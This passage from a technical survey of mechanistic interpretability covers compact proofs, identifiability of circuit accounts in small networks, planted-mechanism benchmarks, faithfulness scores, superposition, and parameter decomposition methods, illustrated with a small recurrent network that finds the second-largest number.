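A program based on the coset account could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network, although the account's description of individual neurons is largely correct. The idealised coset networks scored the right answers above the wrong ones, but the possible effect of their differences from the trained networks was larger than that lead. Wu and colleagues wrote the programs for both accounts, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions for the coset account may have been harsher than necessary. Such choices can matter a lot. In the task of finding the largest of four numbers, one change in how the proof combined its parts halved the guarantee, even though the account stayed the same.

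A more general objection is that even when an account is mostly right, the trained weights contain small leftovers with no apparent structure, and a proof has to cover the case where these combine in the most harmful way. If a hundred errors of 0.1 have random signs, they typically add up to about 1, but a proof without further information must allow for 10. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they approximated three matrices that the network multiplies together. Each approximation was close, but the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee became trivial. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, a researcher could understand everything about a network that has an explanation and still be unable to prove much about its accuracy.

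Mechanistic estimates avoid part of this problem because they are meant to be accurate but not guaranteed. Gross and colleagues, whose project ARC funded, suggest moving in that direction, from worst-case proofs to arguments about typical cases. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) still recommends compact proofs for judging accounts found by other methods, because it treats accuracy and simplicity as virtues of an explanation, and compact proofs favor accounts that have both.

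The 432-parameter network would be a hard case for such a proof. It applies the same weights ten times, so a worst-case error that grew by half at each step would be almost 58 times as large by the end. Many sequences also leave little room for error, because their two largest numbers are close together. The group networks suggest that correctly describing each of the eleven densely connected neurons might not be enough for a proof. The coset account correctly described nearly every neuron in the group networks but still gave no guarantee. The proofs worked only once the account included the numbers that the neurons shared.

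## Networks whose mechanisms are known or can all be listed

The rival accounts of group multiplication passed many of the same tests. In a large network, nobody can tell how many other accounts would also pass, because there are too many to try. Some networks are small enough that researchers can test every possible account. Others contain a mechanism that researchers deliberately built in, so they can compare a proposed account with the known mechanism.

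Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data allow only one value for it. If we know only that two numbers add up to 10, neither number is identifiable. Similarly, an account of a network is identifiable if no other account fits the evidence.

### Every account of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks to compute logic functions such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They used two methods to search for mechanistic accounts of their main example, a network with two inputs, two layers of three neurons each and one output.

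The circuit-first search tried removing every possible combination of parts from the network and kept each remaining circuit that still computed XOR perfectly on its own. The researchers then tried to read every neuron in each circuit as a logic gate. A valid reading splits the neuron's activations into a low range (0) and a high range (1), and the resulting 0s and 1s must match the gate's output for the values of the neurons that feed into it.

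The algorithm-first search began with a logical formula for XOR and looked for neurons that might hold its intermediate results. The researchers tested each placement by patching in activations from another input and checking whether the network's output matched the formula's output when the same intermediate result was swapped. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the outputs match, and the researchers accepted only placements that scored 100%.

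The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 valid interpretations each, which gives about 45,500 accounts of a single seven-neuron network. The algorithm-first search covered only two formulas and found 159 perfect placements, including some for each formula.

Larger networks had more accounts. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five. The researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect placement. The numbers fell as networks had to compute more functions at once, up to about four functions, probably because they had fewer spare neurons.

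### Two readings of one XOR network

Méloux and colleagues list all 24 valid readings of one circuit, which has two neurons in each layer. In several of these readings, the neurons have the following values:

| Inputs | Neuron 1: "not both" | Neuron 2: "neither" | Neuron 3: "equal" | Neuron 4: "different" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0 and one 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
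| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One explanation is that the output reverses neuron 3 and doesn't depend on neuron 4, and another is that it copies neuron 4 and doesn't depend on neuron 3. Both match the output for every input, because neurons 3 and 4 always have opposite values.

Patching could tell these readings apart. Suppose the inputs are 0 and 1, and we give neuron 3 the activation it has when both inputs are 0, leaving neuron 4 unchanged. The output should change to 0 if it reverses neuron 3, but stay at 1 if it copies neuron 4. The circuit-first search did not include this test, which would have ruled out some of its 24 readings.

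Other readings swap the labels of neurons 1 and 2. This is possible because each neuron has three levels, so its label depends on where the threshold is set. According to the thresholds in the list, neuron 1 is above 0.321 when both inputs are 0, between −0.003 and 0.321 when one input is 1, and below −0.003 when both are 1. It therefore reads as "not both" with a threshold of −0.003 and as "neither" with a threshold of 0.321. Neuron 2's levels are in the same order. It would be more accurate to say that both neurons count the inputs that are 1, but the search allowed only two values per neuron, and part of the ambiguity comes from that restriction.

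Patching does not remove all of the ambiguity. In the same network, four of the 56 formulas the researchers tried had perfect placements, 12 in total. Two of these formulas are really the same. One combines "not both" with "at least one", while the other combines "both" with "neither" and reverses the result, so they differ only in which value counts as 1. But "at least one" could be placed in either of two neurons, and patching either neuron changed the answer as the formula predicted, so the evidence does not determine where the network holds it.

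The problem is therefore real, but the headline numbers make it look larger than it is. Many of the perfect circuits probably also overlap heavily, since adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit. And a circuit that works alone may not be the part that the intact network relies on.

It is less clear how far this applies to trained networks of a realistic size. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, but searched only its last few layers, which have ten neurons counting their inputs. They found 3,209 perfect circuits there.

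### When the mapping is too flexible

In the XOR networks, each intermediate result had to sit in particular neurons. Researchers often relax this requirement because a quantity may be spread over many neurons, as in the dial example. They convert a layer's activations into new coordinates, patch some of those coordinates, and convert back. If the conversion is linear, it amounts to rotating the activations.

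Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the conversion can be any reversible function. They proved that a perfect match then exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
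- Every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to pair with the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The result holds because a layer contains a complete record of the input if no two inputs give the same activations. A complicated enough conversion can compute any quantity in the algorithm from this record, so the account may attribute to the network a quantity that only the conversion computes. After a swap, the conversion can also convert back to whichever activations make the later layers give the algorithm's answer.

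Sutter and colleagues also showed that such conversions can be learned in practice. They used language models from the Pythia family and sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, in which the model must name the person who receives something. They tested an algorithm that first determines the order in which the names appear, then chooses a name. With a flexible conversion, this algorithm perfectly matched models with random weights. It also matched the smallest trained models to some extent, although they cannot do the task. With a linear conversion, it matched only the fully trained larger model almost perfectly.

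Two results make this problem less serious. The conversion failed on names it had not been fitted to. And the theorem guarantees only that a conversion exists, not that anyone can find it. On a different task, the researchers' flexible conversions for one algorithm never did better than about 50%, apparently because they weren't flexible enough.

An account of the eleven densely connected neurons in the 432-parameter network will probably need coordinates that combine several of them. A successful patch is weaker evidence for the account when the researcher has more freedom in choosing those coordinates. Testing on new kinds of sequence and on untrained copies of the network would help to reveal whether the conversion to those coordinates is itself doing the computation that the account attributes to the network.

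### What a finite experiment can establish

An account may be unidentifiable because there is too little data, or because no amount of data from the permitted experiments would settle it. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical test that separates the two cases. The test applies to claims that some number describing the mechanism is above a threshold, such as "these three neurons carry the answer more than 90% of the time".

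Consider all the possible mechanisms for which the claim would be false. Some would be easy to tell apart from the real one, and others would give almost the same results. The information distance D* is the average evidence that one trial provides against the hardest of these to rule out, when the researcher divides the trials among the permitted experiments in the best way. He and colleagues prove that experiments can certify the claim exactly when D* is above zero. Any method that is sure to certify it eventually then needs, on average, at least

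ln(1/α) / D* trials,

where α is the accepted risk of certifying a false claim.

For example, suppose that patching a set of neurons transfers the answer 95% of the time, and we want to certify that the true rate is above 90% with a 5% risk of error. D* is about 0.0167, so we need at least 179 trials on average. If the true rate is 91%, D* falls to about 0.0006 and the minimum rises to about 5,200. Real tests need more trials than the minimum, often several times as many.

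The result assumes that the researcher specifies the possible mechanisms and chooses from a finite list of experiments, and that each mechanism fixes the probabilities of the experiments' results. The minimum cost is attainable only in the limit as the accepted risk approaches zero.

If two mechanisms give identical results in every permitted experiment, D* is zero for any claim that is true of only one of them. He and colleagues built a recurrent network and a chain without feedback whose outputs have the same probabilities for every input at a chosen delay, so no number of input-output tests at that delay can tell them apart. But recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

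For the two XOR readings, D* is likewise zero if the researcher may run only input-output tests, but nonzero if the researcher may also patch neuron 3.

He and colleagues also trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence so far contained an odd number of ones. Each network had only six hidden units, so they could calculate exactly how often patching each possible set of units transferred the answer. All 30 networks were 100% accurate, but the smallest set that transferred the answer more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many units a recurrent network spreads a quantity across.

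In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, they certified 220 of 223 claims that some small set of attention heads was enough for a task. They had registered a predicted cost range for each claim, and 89% of the actual costs fell within it. But these claims are modest, because showing that three heads are enough doesn't show what the heads compute, or that no other three would be enough.

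### Whether an account has to be the only one

One way to choose among these accounts is to take the simplest. This would exclude many of the flexible conversions in Sutter and colleagues' experiments, which are much more complicated than the algorithm they are supposed to reveal. ARC's surprise accounting would similarly count every fact needed to specify a conversion toward the total. But simplicity is less useful when the candidates are similarly complex. Méloux and colleagues found that it did not single out one account of their networks, and they doubt that a researcher should reject an entirely different explanation because it uses one more neuron.

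Another way to keep conversions simple is to allow only linear ones. Sutter and colleagues think this is reasonable when there is independent evidence that a network stores the quantity linearly, but they have no general argument that networks do. Networks are known to store some quantities nonlinearly.

Alternatively, several accounts of the same network may be good enough. Méloux and colleagues mention classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations start from different quantities but predict the same results. If two accounts of a network both let us predict and control it, we may not need to choose between them.

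This is right as long as the accounts give the same predictions for everything we plan to do. The two XOR readings do so for every normal input, so either is enough to predict the network's answers. But they give different predictions for what happens when neuron 3 is changed, so at least one of them is inadequate for editing the network. Accounts can also be compatible because they describe different things, as the two descriptions of individual neurons in the group networks turned out to be.

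Keane found that removing almost any neuron from the 432-parameter network greatly reduced its accuracy, which suggests that few smaller circuits would work on their own. There may therefore be less doubt about where the computation happens than about what it is. This result doesn't show how many descriptions of the computation would fit the eleven neurons together.

### Networks with a planted mechanism

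Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by choosing a mechanism first and then building a network that carries it out. ARC built a 22-neuron network this way by hand. For transformers, a compiler called Tracr takes a program written in a small language of operations that transformers can perform, and calculates weights that run it. The network isn't trained, so every part has a known job.

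InterpBench is a collection of small transformers trained with two extra conditions. Swapping the activations of chosen parts must change the output as it would in a given program, and the remaining parts must not affect the output. The weights look more like an ordinary network's than Tracr's do, and the intended mechanism is still known.

These networks can reveal faults in the scores used to compare circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a common score called faithfulness. To calculate it, a researcher keeps the connections in a circuit, replaces the signals on all other connections, and measures how close the output probabilities are to the intact network's. The replacements also give the circuit's own parts unusual inputs, so a circuit may score well because it handles those inputs well.

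Geng and colleagues took the planted circuits from ten InterpBench tasks and made altered versions of the same size by replacing anywhere from one connection to 75% of them. They then compared circuits in pairs, and counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with higher faithfulness agreed less often with the intact network's answers on new inputs. To measure agreement, they always replaced the missing signals with values from other inputs.

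| Replacement used for the faithfulness score | Altered pairs misranked, InterpBench | Altered pairs misranked, four language-model tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Values from other inputs | 0.7–16.3% | 4.4–7.8% |
| Averages | 1.1–21.6% | 6.2–24.7% |
| Zeros | 8.4–70.2% | 18.6–53.4% |

Zero replacement was often very misleading. On one InterpBench task, it misranked 71.7% of the comparisons between the planted circuit and an altered one. In those cases, on average, the circuit with the better score agreed with the intact network 61 percentage points less often than the other one.

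The same problem affected circuits found by four automatic search methods. When ablations used values from other inputs, faithfulness misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs of circuits on the language-model tasks. A better search method would not fix this, because it could find the better circuit and still discard it. Geng and colleagues chose 100 persistent misrankings and restored some of the intact network's signals. This reversed 96 of the misrankings, which supports their explanation.

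Some of the misrankings matter less than others, because many of the differences in agreement were under one percentage point. Faithfulness compares probabilities while agreement counts answers, so the two can differ slightly without either being wrong. Agreement also tests only behaviour, so a circuit could agree with the network on every input and still leave out the planted mechanism, as the XOR circuits show.

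### Are planted mechanisms too clean?

A planted mechanism is usually more cleanly separated into parts than a learned one. Its designer chooses separate steps in advance, and a compiler can give each quantity its own place in the network. Training did not require this separation in the eleven densely connected neurons. A method might recover planted mechanisms reliably because they have the structure it was designed to detect.

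Failures on planted networks are therefore more informative than successes. If a method can't find a mechanism in a network designed around it, we have little reason to trust the method on a messier network. A success shows only that the method works when the mechanism has that form. Planted networks were not uniformly easier in Geng and colleagues' results. When the missing signals came from other inputs, the highest misranking rate was on an InterpBench task.

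A network with a planted mechanism may still have more than one valid account. The designer knows the mechanism is there, but training could add a second route to the same answer. InterpBench's condition on the remaining parts of the network is meant to prevent this.

Planting a deliberately dense mechanism would be more useful for studying densely connected neurons. The dial, whose four neurons share a pointer, is a very small example. A recurrent version that updated the pointer at each step would test whether a method can recover a quantity that neurons share.

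### Circuits that change with the data

Another way to test a search method is to run it twice and compare the circuits it finds. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated a family of circuit searches on three language models while varying the data or the settings. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in either.

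Resampling the same data at random gave an average overlap of 0.56, at which two circuits with 20 connections each would share about 14. Paraphrasing the prompts gave a higher overlap, 0.80. Changing the settings could have a much larger effect. On one task, a circuit with nine connections shared only one with the typical circuit, which had six, for an overlap of 0.07.

Some of this instability comes from the models themselves. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection varied from input to input by about half its average size. A common approximation of this effect added noise, often making the variation larger than the average.

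Many of the circuits were poor, and those in the example with one shared connection disagreed with the full model on more than two-thirds of inputs, so the results don't show that several good accounts exist. Méloux and colleagues likewise note that a circuit may be unstable because the search is noisy, even if more data would eventually lead to a single answer. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8.

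### Testing each step of an account

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a set of conditions, or axioms, that apply to every step of an account as well as to its final answer. The researcher divides the network and the account into the same number of steps. One function translates the network's activations into the account's terms, and another translates those terms back into activations.

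| Axiom | Test | What must match |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prefix equivalence | Run the account from the input up to a given step | The network's translated state at that step |
| 2. Component equivalence | Translate the network's state before a step, then run only that step of the account | The network's translated state after the step |
| 3. Prefix replaceability | Run the account up to a given step, translate back, and let the network finish | The intact network's answer |
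| 4. Component replaceability | Replace only one step of the network with the account's version | The intact network's answer |

Axioms 1 and 3 are needed because small errors can build up. If each step of an account is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all the steps in a ten-step account are right only about 60% of the time.

Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on a transformer trained to solve a logic puzzle called 2-SAT. A formula consists of clauses such as "x is true or y is false", and the network must decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, so there were at most 2⁵ = 32 choices. The two-layer network was right 99.76% of the time.

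In this account, the first layer collects the two halves of each clause in one place. In the second layer, 34 of the 512 neurons respond to formulas that particular truth assignments satisfy. The readout then outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

They described the 34 neurons in two ways. In the simple version, a neuron is active if the formula is satisfied by any choice on its list. But satisfying some choices made certain neurons less active, so they also fitted a more detailed version with decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions about the choices. These are the upper estimates of how often each axiom failed:

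| Step | Axiom 1 | Axiom 2 | Axiom 3 | Axiom 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the clauses | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Try the choices, simple version | 30.9% | 30.9% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Try the choices, detailed version | 18.2% | 18.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Combine the results, after the simple version | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Combine the results, after the detailed version | 1.3% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

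The simple version gave the network's answer more often than the detailed one, but it was much worse at predicting which neurons were active. A test of the final answer alone would have favoured the less accurate description of the neurons, because any active neuron is enough for the answer "satisfiable", so mistakes about the others often don't change the answer. The 18.2% is less bad than it looks, because one wrong neuron out of 34 counts as a failure.

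The low error rates for replacing the neurons depend partly on how Palumbo and colleagues convert the account's results back into activations. They count a neuron as active above 0.5, but set active neurons to 2 when inserting the results. Without this boost, the replacement changed 13.5% of answers with the simple version and 24.9% with the detailed one. The account therefore describes which neurons are active better than how strongly they activate.

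Whether an account satisfies the axioms also depends on how closely two states have to match. Palumbo and colleagues applied them to the account that a network does modular addition by adding angles. The account passed almost perfectly when they counted two states as equal if both led to the same results later, but failed on every input when they instead compared the middle step's values rounded to one decimal place. The axioms cover only what goes into a step and what comes out, not the arithmetic inside it, where later work on modular addition found more to explain.

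The axioms provide a definite way to test a vague proposal about the eleven densely connected neurons. Keane suggests that the quantity these neurons share is a direction that marks a position. To test this, a researcher would read the direction from the activations, predict what it will be after the next number, rebuild all eleven activations from the prediction, and run the rest of the network. If the answers changed, the direction would be leaving out something that the network uses. Repeating this from the first number to the tenth would show whether the omissions build up.

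## Fifty neurons computing a hundred functions: splitting weights instead of neurons

An account of the eleven densely connected neurons might describe parts that span several neurons, such as patterns in the weights, rather than give each neuron a separate role. Researchers have developed methods for finding such parts and tested them on a network in which 50 neurons together compute 100 simple functions. Because the researchers had chosen the functions, this seemed to be a densely connected group for which the correct account was already known.

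### How four neurons can hold six features

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. Suppose a network has four neurons and must keep track of six features, A to F. There are six ways to choose two neurons out of four, so each feature can have its own pair:

| Feature | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 4 | 3, 4 |

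Each feature adds its strength to both of its neurons. To read a feature, the network adds the activations of that feature's two neurons, subtracts those of the other two, halves the result and applies a ReLU. If only A is present, with strength 1, the activations are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The reading for A is 1 and the other five readings are 0. If A and B are both present with strength 1, the activations are 2, 1, 1 and 0. The readings for A and B are then 1 and the other four are 0.

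The scheme fails when two features with no neuron in common are present together. When A and F are both present, for example, all four neurons are at 1 and every reading is 0. If the features occur independently, such a clash happens on about 1 input in 830 when each feature is present 2% of the time, and on 58% of inputs when each is present half the time.

Researchers call this sharing superposition. It works well only when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Elhage and colleagues showed this with a network that had to store five features as two numbers (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2022). The network stored only the two most important features when many were present at once, but it stored more than two when features were rare.

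Tests on single neurons work badly here. Neuron 1 serves A, B and C, so if the features vary independently and by the same amount, its correlation with each is only about 0.58. Setting the neuron to zero when A is present halves the reading for A and produces readings of ½ for D and E, which are absent.

Sharing neurons also creates connections that serve no purpose. In this network, A lowers the input to F's final ReLU by 1, although the two features are unrelated. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, and consider them a central problem in explaining a whole network rather than just its response to one example.

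### A network built to share its neurons

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a network with 50 neurons to compute 100 functions. It receives 100 numbers between −1 and 1, most of them zero, and must return x + ReLU(x) for each one. For an input of 0.6 the right output is 1.2, and for −0.6 it is −0.6. A bypass carries the inputs directly to the output, so the neurons only have to supply the ReLU part of each function.

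The obvious solution gives 50 of the functions a neuron each and ignores the rest. An ignored function has an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is active, so the average over all 100 functions is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network did better, with a loss of about 0.06, and it handled all the functions about equally well. It spread each function across several neurons, with each neuron contributing to several functions.

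Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation". It looked like superposition applied to computing as well as storing, but they suspected that the network's solution depended less on sparse inputs than superposition should.

### Three demands on a component

Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, treats the network's weights as one long list of numbers. It writes this list as a sum of other lists of the same length, called parameter components, which have to meet three demands:

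- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the network's weights. This is stricter than the faithfulness score for circuits described earlier, which compares only outputs.
- **Minimality:** on any input, a few components are enough to reproduce the network's output.
- **Simplicity:** each component uses as little of the network's machinery as possible.

In the four-neuron example, the weights from the features to the neurons form a table with four rows and six columns. We can split it into six tables that each keep one column, have zeros everywhere else, and add up to the original. If only A and B are present, the network needs just two of the six. Each table is also rank-one, the simplest kind, because it responds to one quantity and sends one fixed pattern to the neurons. Four tables that each keep one row would also add up to the original, but the network would then need two of them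 for A instead of one.

In a trained network nobody knows the columns in advance, so the method starts with random components and improves them by gradient descent. It repeats these steps:

1. Measure how far the sum of the components is from the network's weights.
2. Estimate from gradients how much each component affects the output on the current inputs.
3. Keep only the most influential components, add them up, and run this reduced network on the same inputs.
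4. Penalise any difference between its outputs and the original network's.
5. Penalise the components in use for having a higher rank, or spanning more layers, than they need.

The researcher has to choose how many components to keep in step 3.

Braun and colleagues trained 130 components because some stop responding to any input during training. They obtained one component for each of the 100 functions, and it used the same neurons that the original network used for that function. They then ablated half of the components at a time. The output barely changed unless they removed the component for the active input, in which case the error rose sharply. The ablations therefore confirmed which function would fail, as predicted from the component's weights.

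The match was imperfect. Some components also helped compute a second function, so removing them caused errors on that function too. The components were somewhat too small. When the 50 neurons were divided between two layers, the method found components that spanned both layers, but more of them mixed two functions.

### Replacing the fixed number with random ablations

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) tried to fix two problems with this method. Every component was as large as the whole network, so splitting larger networks took too much computation. The results also depended heavily on the number of components kept, which researchers would not normally know in advance.

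To reduce the cost, they split each table of weights into rank-one pieces called subcomponents, which they could group into larger components afterwards. To avoid choosing a number, they gave every subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. A very small network predicts g from how strongly the input drives that subcomponent. During training, the method multiplies the subcomponent by

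m = g + (1 − g)·r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays intact. One with g = 0 can end up anywhere between intact and completely removed. The method penalises any resulting change in the network's output, and a separate penalty pushes all the values of g towards zero.

Ablating by random amounts is a stricter test than removing all the supposedly unneeded pieces at once. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both might seem unnecessary. But if we multiply the first by 0.2 and the second by 0.8, they contribute 1 − 4 = −3, and the output is wrong.

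On the hundred-function network, the new method again split the neurons' incoming weights into 100 pieces, one for each function. The first method had split the outgoing weights the same way, but the new method split them into 50 pieces that seemed to be needed together on every input, so they amounted to a single block.

In the earlier account of how the network uses its neurons, each function has its own route from the neurons to the output, while in the later one, a shared readout converts the whole pattern of activations at once. Both sets of components add up to the trained weights, so testing for faithfulness can't show which account is right. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the earlier split was wrong and attributed the error to a poor choice of how many components to keep. Their own components matched the original neurons' contributions more closely, which supports their conclusion.

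The new method's results still depend on the strength of the penalty on g. When the penalty was too strong, the readout again split into roughly one piece per function, and the reduced network's errors rose. When it was too weak, a single input used many pieces.

### What the fifty neurons were really doing

The bypass mattered more than intended. It uses a fixed table of random numbers to spread the 100 inputs over 1,000 activations, then uses the same table to turn them back into 100 outputs. Each input has its own random direction among the 1,000 activations. These directions are not exactly perpendicular, and two of them typically overlap by about 1/√1000, or 0.03. An input of 1 therefore leaks about 0.03, positive or negative, into each of the other 99 outputs. These leaks raised the loss, so the neurons could lower it by correcting them as well as by computing ReLU functions.

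Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, separated the two tasks. They replaced the bypass with a simpler network trained to produce

y = ReLU(x) + M·x,

where M is a table that mixes the inputs in the same way as the leaks. They could then change the size of M or remove it. The network's advantage over the obvious solution grew with M, up to a point, and vanished without it. They also trained a network with the mixing and then continued its training without it. Its loss immediately rose to the level of the obvious solution or higher. The neurons' weights lay mostly within 50 directions that M itself picks out, as we would expect if the neurons were fitted to the mixing.

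Bhagat and colleagues did not work out the whole mechanism, hence the "probably" in their title. But their evidence is strong, because they changed the suspected cause directly and the effect changed with it.

The reanalysis contradicts the claim that the network had learned an efficient way to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. It doesn't show that the components describe the weights badly. They still add up to the trained network, and removing one still damages the output for one input. The ablation tests could not have revealed the problem because they compared the reduced network with the original network, not with the ReLU functions. Any behaviour the original network had learned, including corrections for leaks, counted as correct.

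Bushnaq and colleagues also noted that their split seemed to match an unpublished theory of computation in superposition. That match is weaker support for the split if the network was not computing in superposition. The researchers had designed the task and still misjudged what it rewarded, so knowing a network's intended function is not enough to know its mechanism. Someone had to change the task and retrain the network to find the mistake.

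### A version that does share its neurons

*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) removed the bypass and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of the usual square. Squared error favours the obvious solution of computing some functions perfectly and ignoring the others. The fourth power gives large errors more weight. For example, an error of 1 on one function and 0 on another adds up to 1 under either measure. An error of 0.8 on both adds up to 1.28 with squares, which is worse, but 0.82 with fourth powers, which is better.

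This time there were no leaks to exploit, and the 50 neurons learned all 100 functions about equally well. Each function uses five to seven neurons, and each neuron contributes to 10 to 12 functions. The arrangement resembles the pairs in the four-neuron example. An active input strongly drives the neurons in its own set, with weights of about 0.34, and slightly suppresses the others, with weights of about −0.02. The readout roughly reverses the input weights.

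Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether the set of neurons identifies the function. They placed the activations that one input produced on its own neurons onto another function's neurons. In every case, the second function's output was the largest. They then rebuilt the network from the list of sets and three numbers: one weight for neurons inside a set, one for neurons outside it, and the overall strength of the readout. Its error was 1.13 times the trained network's. The best solution without sharing had an error about 26 times as large.

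The account leaves some details unexplained. The weights within a set are not all equal, and making them equal harms performance. Neurons that serve more functions tend to have smaller weights, which explains about two-thirds of this variation.

How much the account has to contain depends on what we want to predict. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also invented sets of neurons, chosen to overlap as little as possible, and the best version had an error 1.12 times that of the trained network. To predict performance, we therefore need only the three numbers and a rule for choosing sets. But to predict what happens when we remove a particular neuron, we need to know which functions use it. Listing the neurons for all 100 functions takes more than 2,000 bits, still far less than the 320,000 bits in the network's 10,000 weights, at 32 bits each.

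Like the integral account of modular addition, this one describes a whole group of neurons with one rule. But the network has only one layer, which makes it much simpler than the recurrent case. *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) describes dense circuits in another small network, which has to detect whether both inputs in each possible pair are present.

### Splitting a language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, extended parameter decomposition to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026) still calls this method the state of the art.

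The main change is that the method now searches for harmful ablations as well as trying random ones. It repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the unneeded subcomponents to make the output worse, then trains the subcomponents to withstand this. It can't adjust the strength of any subcomponent it has marked as fully needed. This is similar to the "pessimal" ablation in compact proofs, but the search can miss the worst case, so passing it doesn't guarantee that the subcomponents would withstand every allowed ablation.

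The researchers made 38,912 subcomponents available for the model's 24 tables of weights, and the method used about 10,000. At each position in a text, it marked an average of 205 as needed, about 2% of those in use. The number in use stayed about the same when the researchers halved or quadrupled the number available. This is encouraging, because the number of parts in an account shouldn't depend on how many the researcher allows.

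They then measured how well the model predicted text with different subcomponents running:

| Subcomponents running | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All of them | 2.72 |
| Unneeded ones weakened by random amounts | 2.84 |
| Only those with some causal importance | 2.94 |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

These small differences represent a lot of training. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. So the subcomponents marked as needed reproduce a much weaker model, and the ones marked as unneeded still contribute something.

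Deliberately harmful ablations did much more damage. The KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions, was 0.83 after the search had made 20 adjustments, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. At 25, some words that are likely under one model have almost no probability under the other. The researchers argue that complete resistance to such attacks would not necessarily be desirable. But a subcomponent is not really unneeded if weakening it along with others can ruin the output.

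Tests of individual subcomponents were more successful. Transformers often attend to the word just before the current one, and researchers usually look for a single attention head that does this. Here, the weights of one pair of subcomponents implied attention to recent words in several heads. As expected, removing one member of the pair sharply reduced attention to recent words, while removing most other subcomponents of the same type changed average attention very little. The pair spans several heads, much as a component might span the eleven neurons.

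### Making or finding sparse circuits

A more direct way to avoid dense groups is to train networks without them. In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models with most of their weights at zero, so each neuron has few connections to trace.

A sparse network can't share its neurons among features as freely as a dense one, so it has to be larger to do the same work, or do it less well. The four-neuron example would need six neurons if each could serve only one feature, and the hundred-function network would need 100. A sparse network trained to find the second-largest number would also be a different network from the original, so we might be able to read all of its neurons and still not know what the original eleven do.

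Ordinary language models may already be sparser than they seem. Arora, Wu and colleagues (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to subjects. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the others to their average values. Keeping about 200 of the more than 450,000 neurons preserved nearly all of the preference. Ablating those 200 instead removed nearly all of it.

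Earlier studies had found neurons much less useful, partly because they measured each layer's output, after the layer's weights had mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the activations before this mixing, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller. With a better way of estimating each neuron's effect, circuits made of neurons were as small as those made of features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to re-express activations as a few active features.

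The neurons in a small circuit for one behaviour may not have simple roles. In the four-neuron example, A needs only two neurons, and each also serves two other features. The 200 neurons may likewise take part in many behaviours besides verb agreement. Still, the result suggests a test for the network that finds the second-largest number, where almost every ablation lowers overall accuracy. A researcher could look for a small set of neurons that matters for each gap between the two largest numbers.

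### What a split of the eleven neurons would have to look like

The 187 weights into the eleven neurons form a table with 11 rows, one per neuron, and 17 columns, one for the input and one for each of the 16 neurons. Splitting this table by row gives eleven rank-one components that add up to the original. When a neuron is silent, its row isn't needed at that step, because shrinking a negative total leaves it negative and the ReLU still returns zero. Even this trivial split therefore meets the three demands to some extent. A better split would need fewer components at a typical step than there are active neurons.

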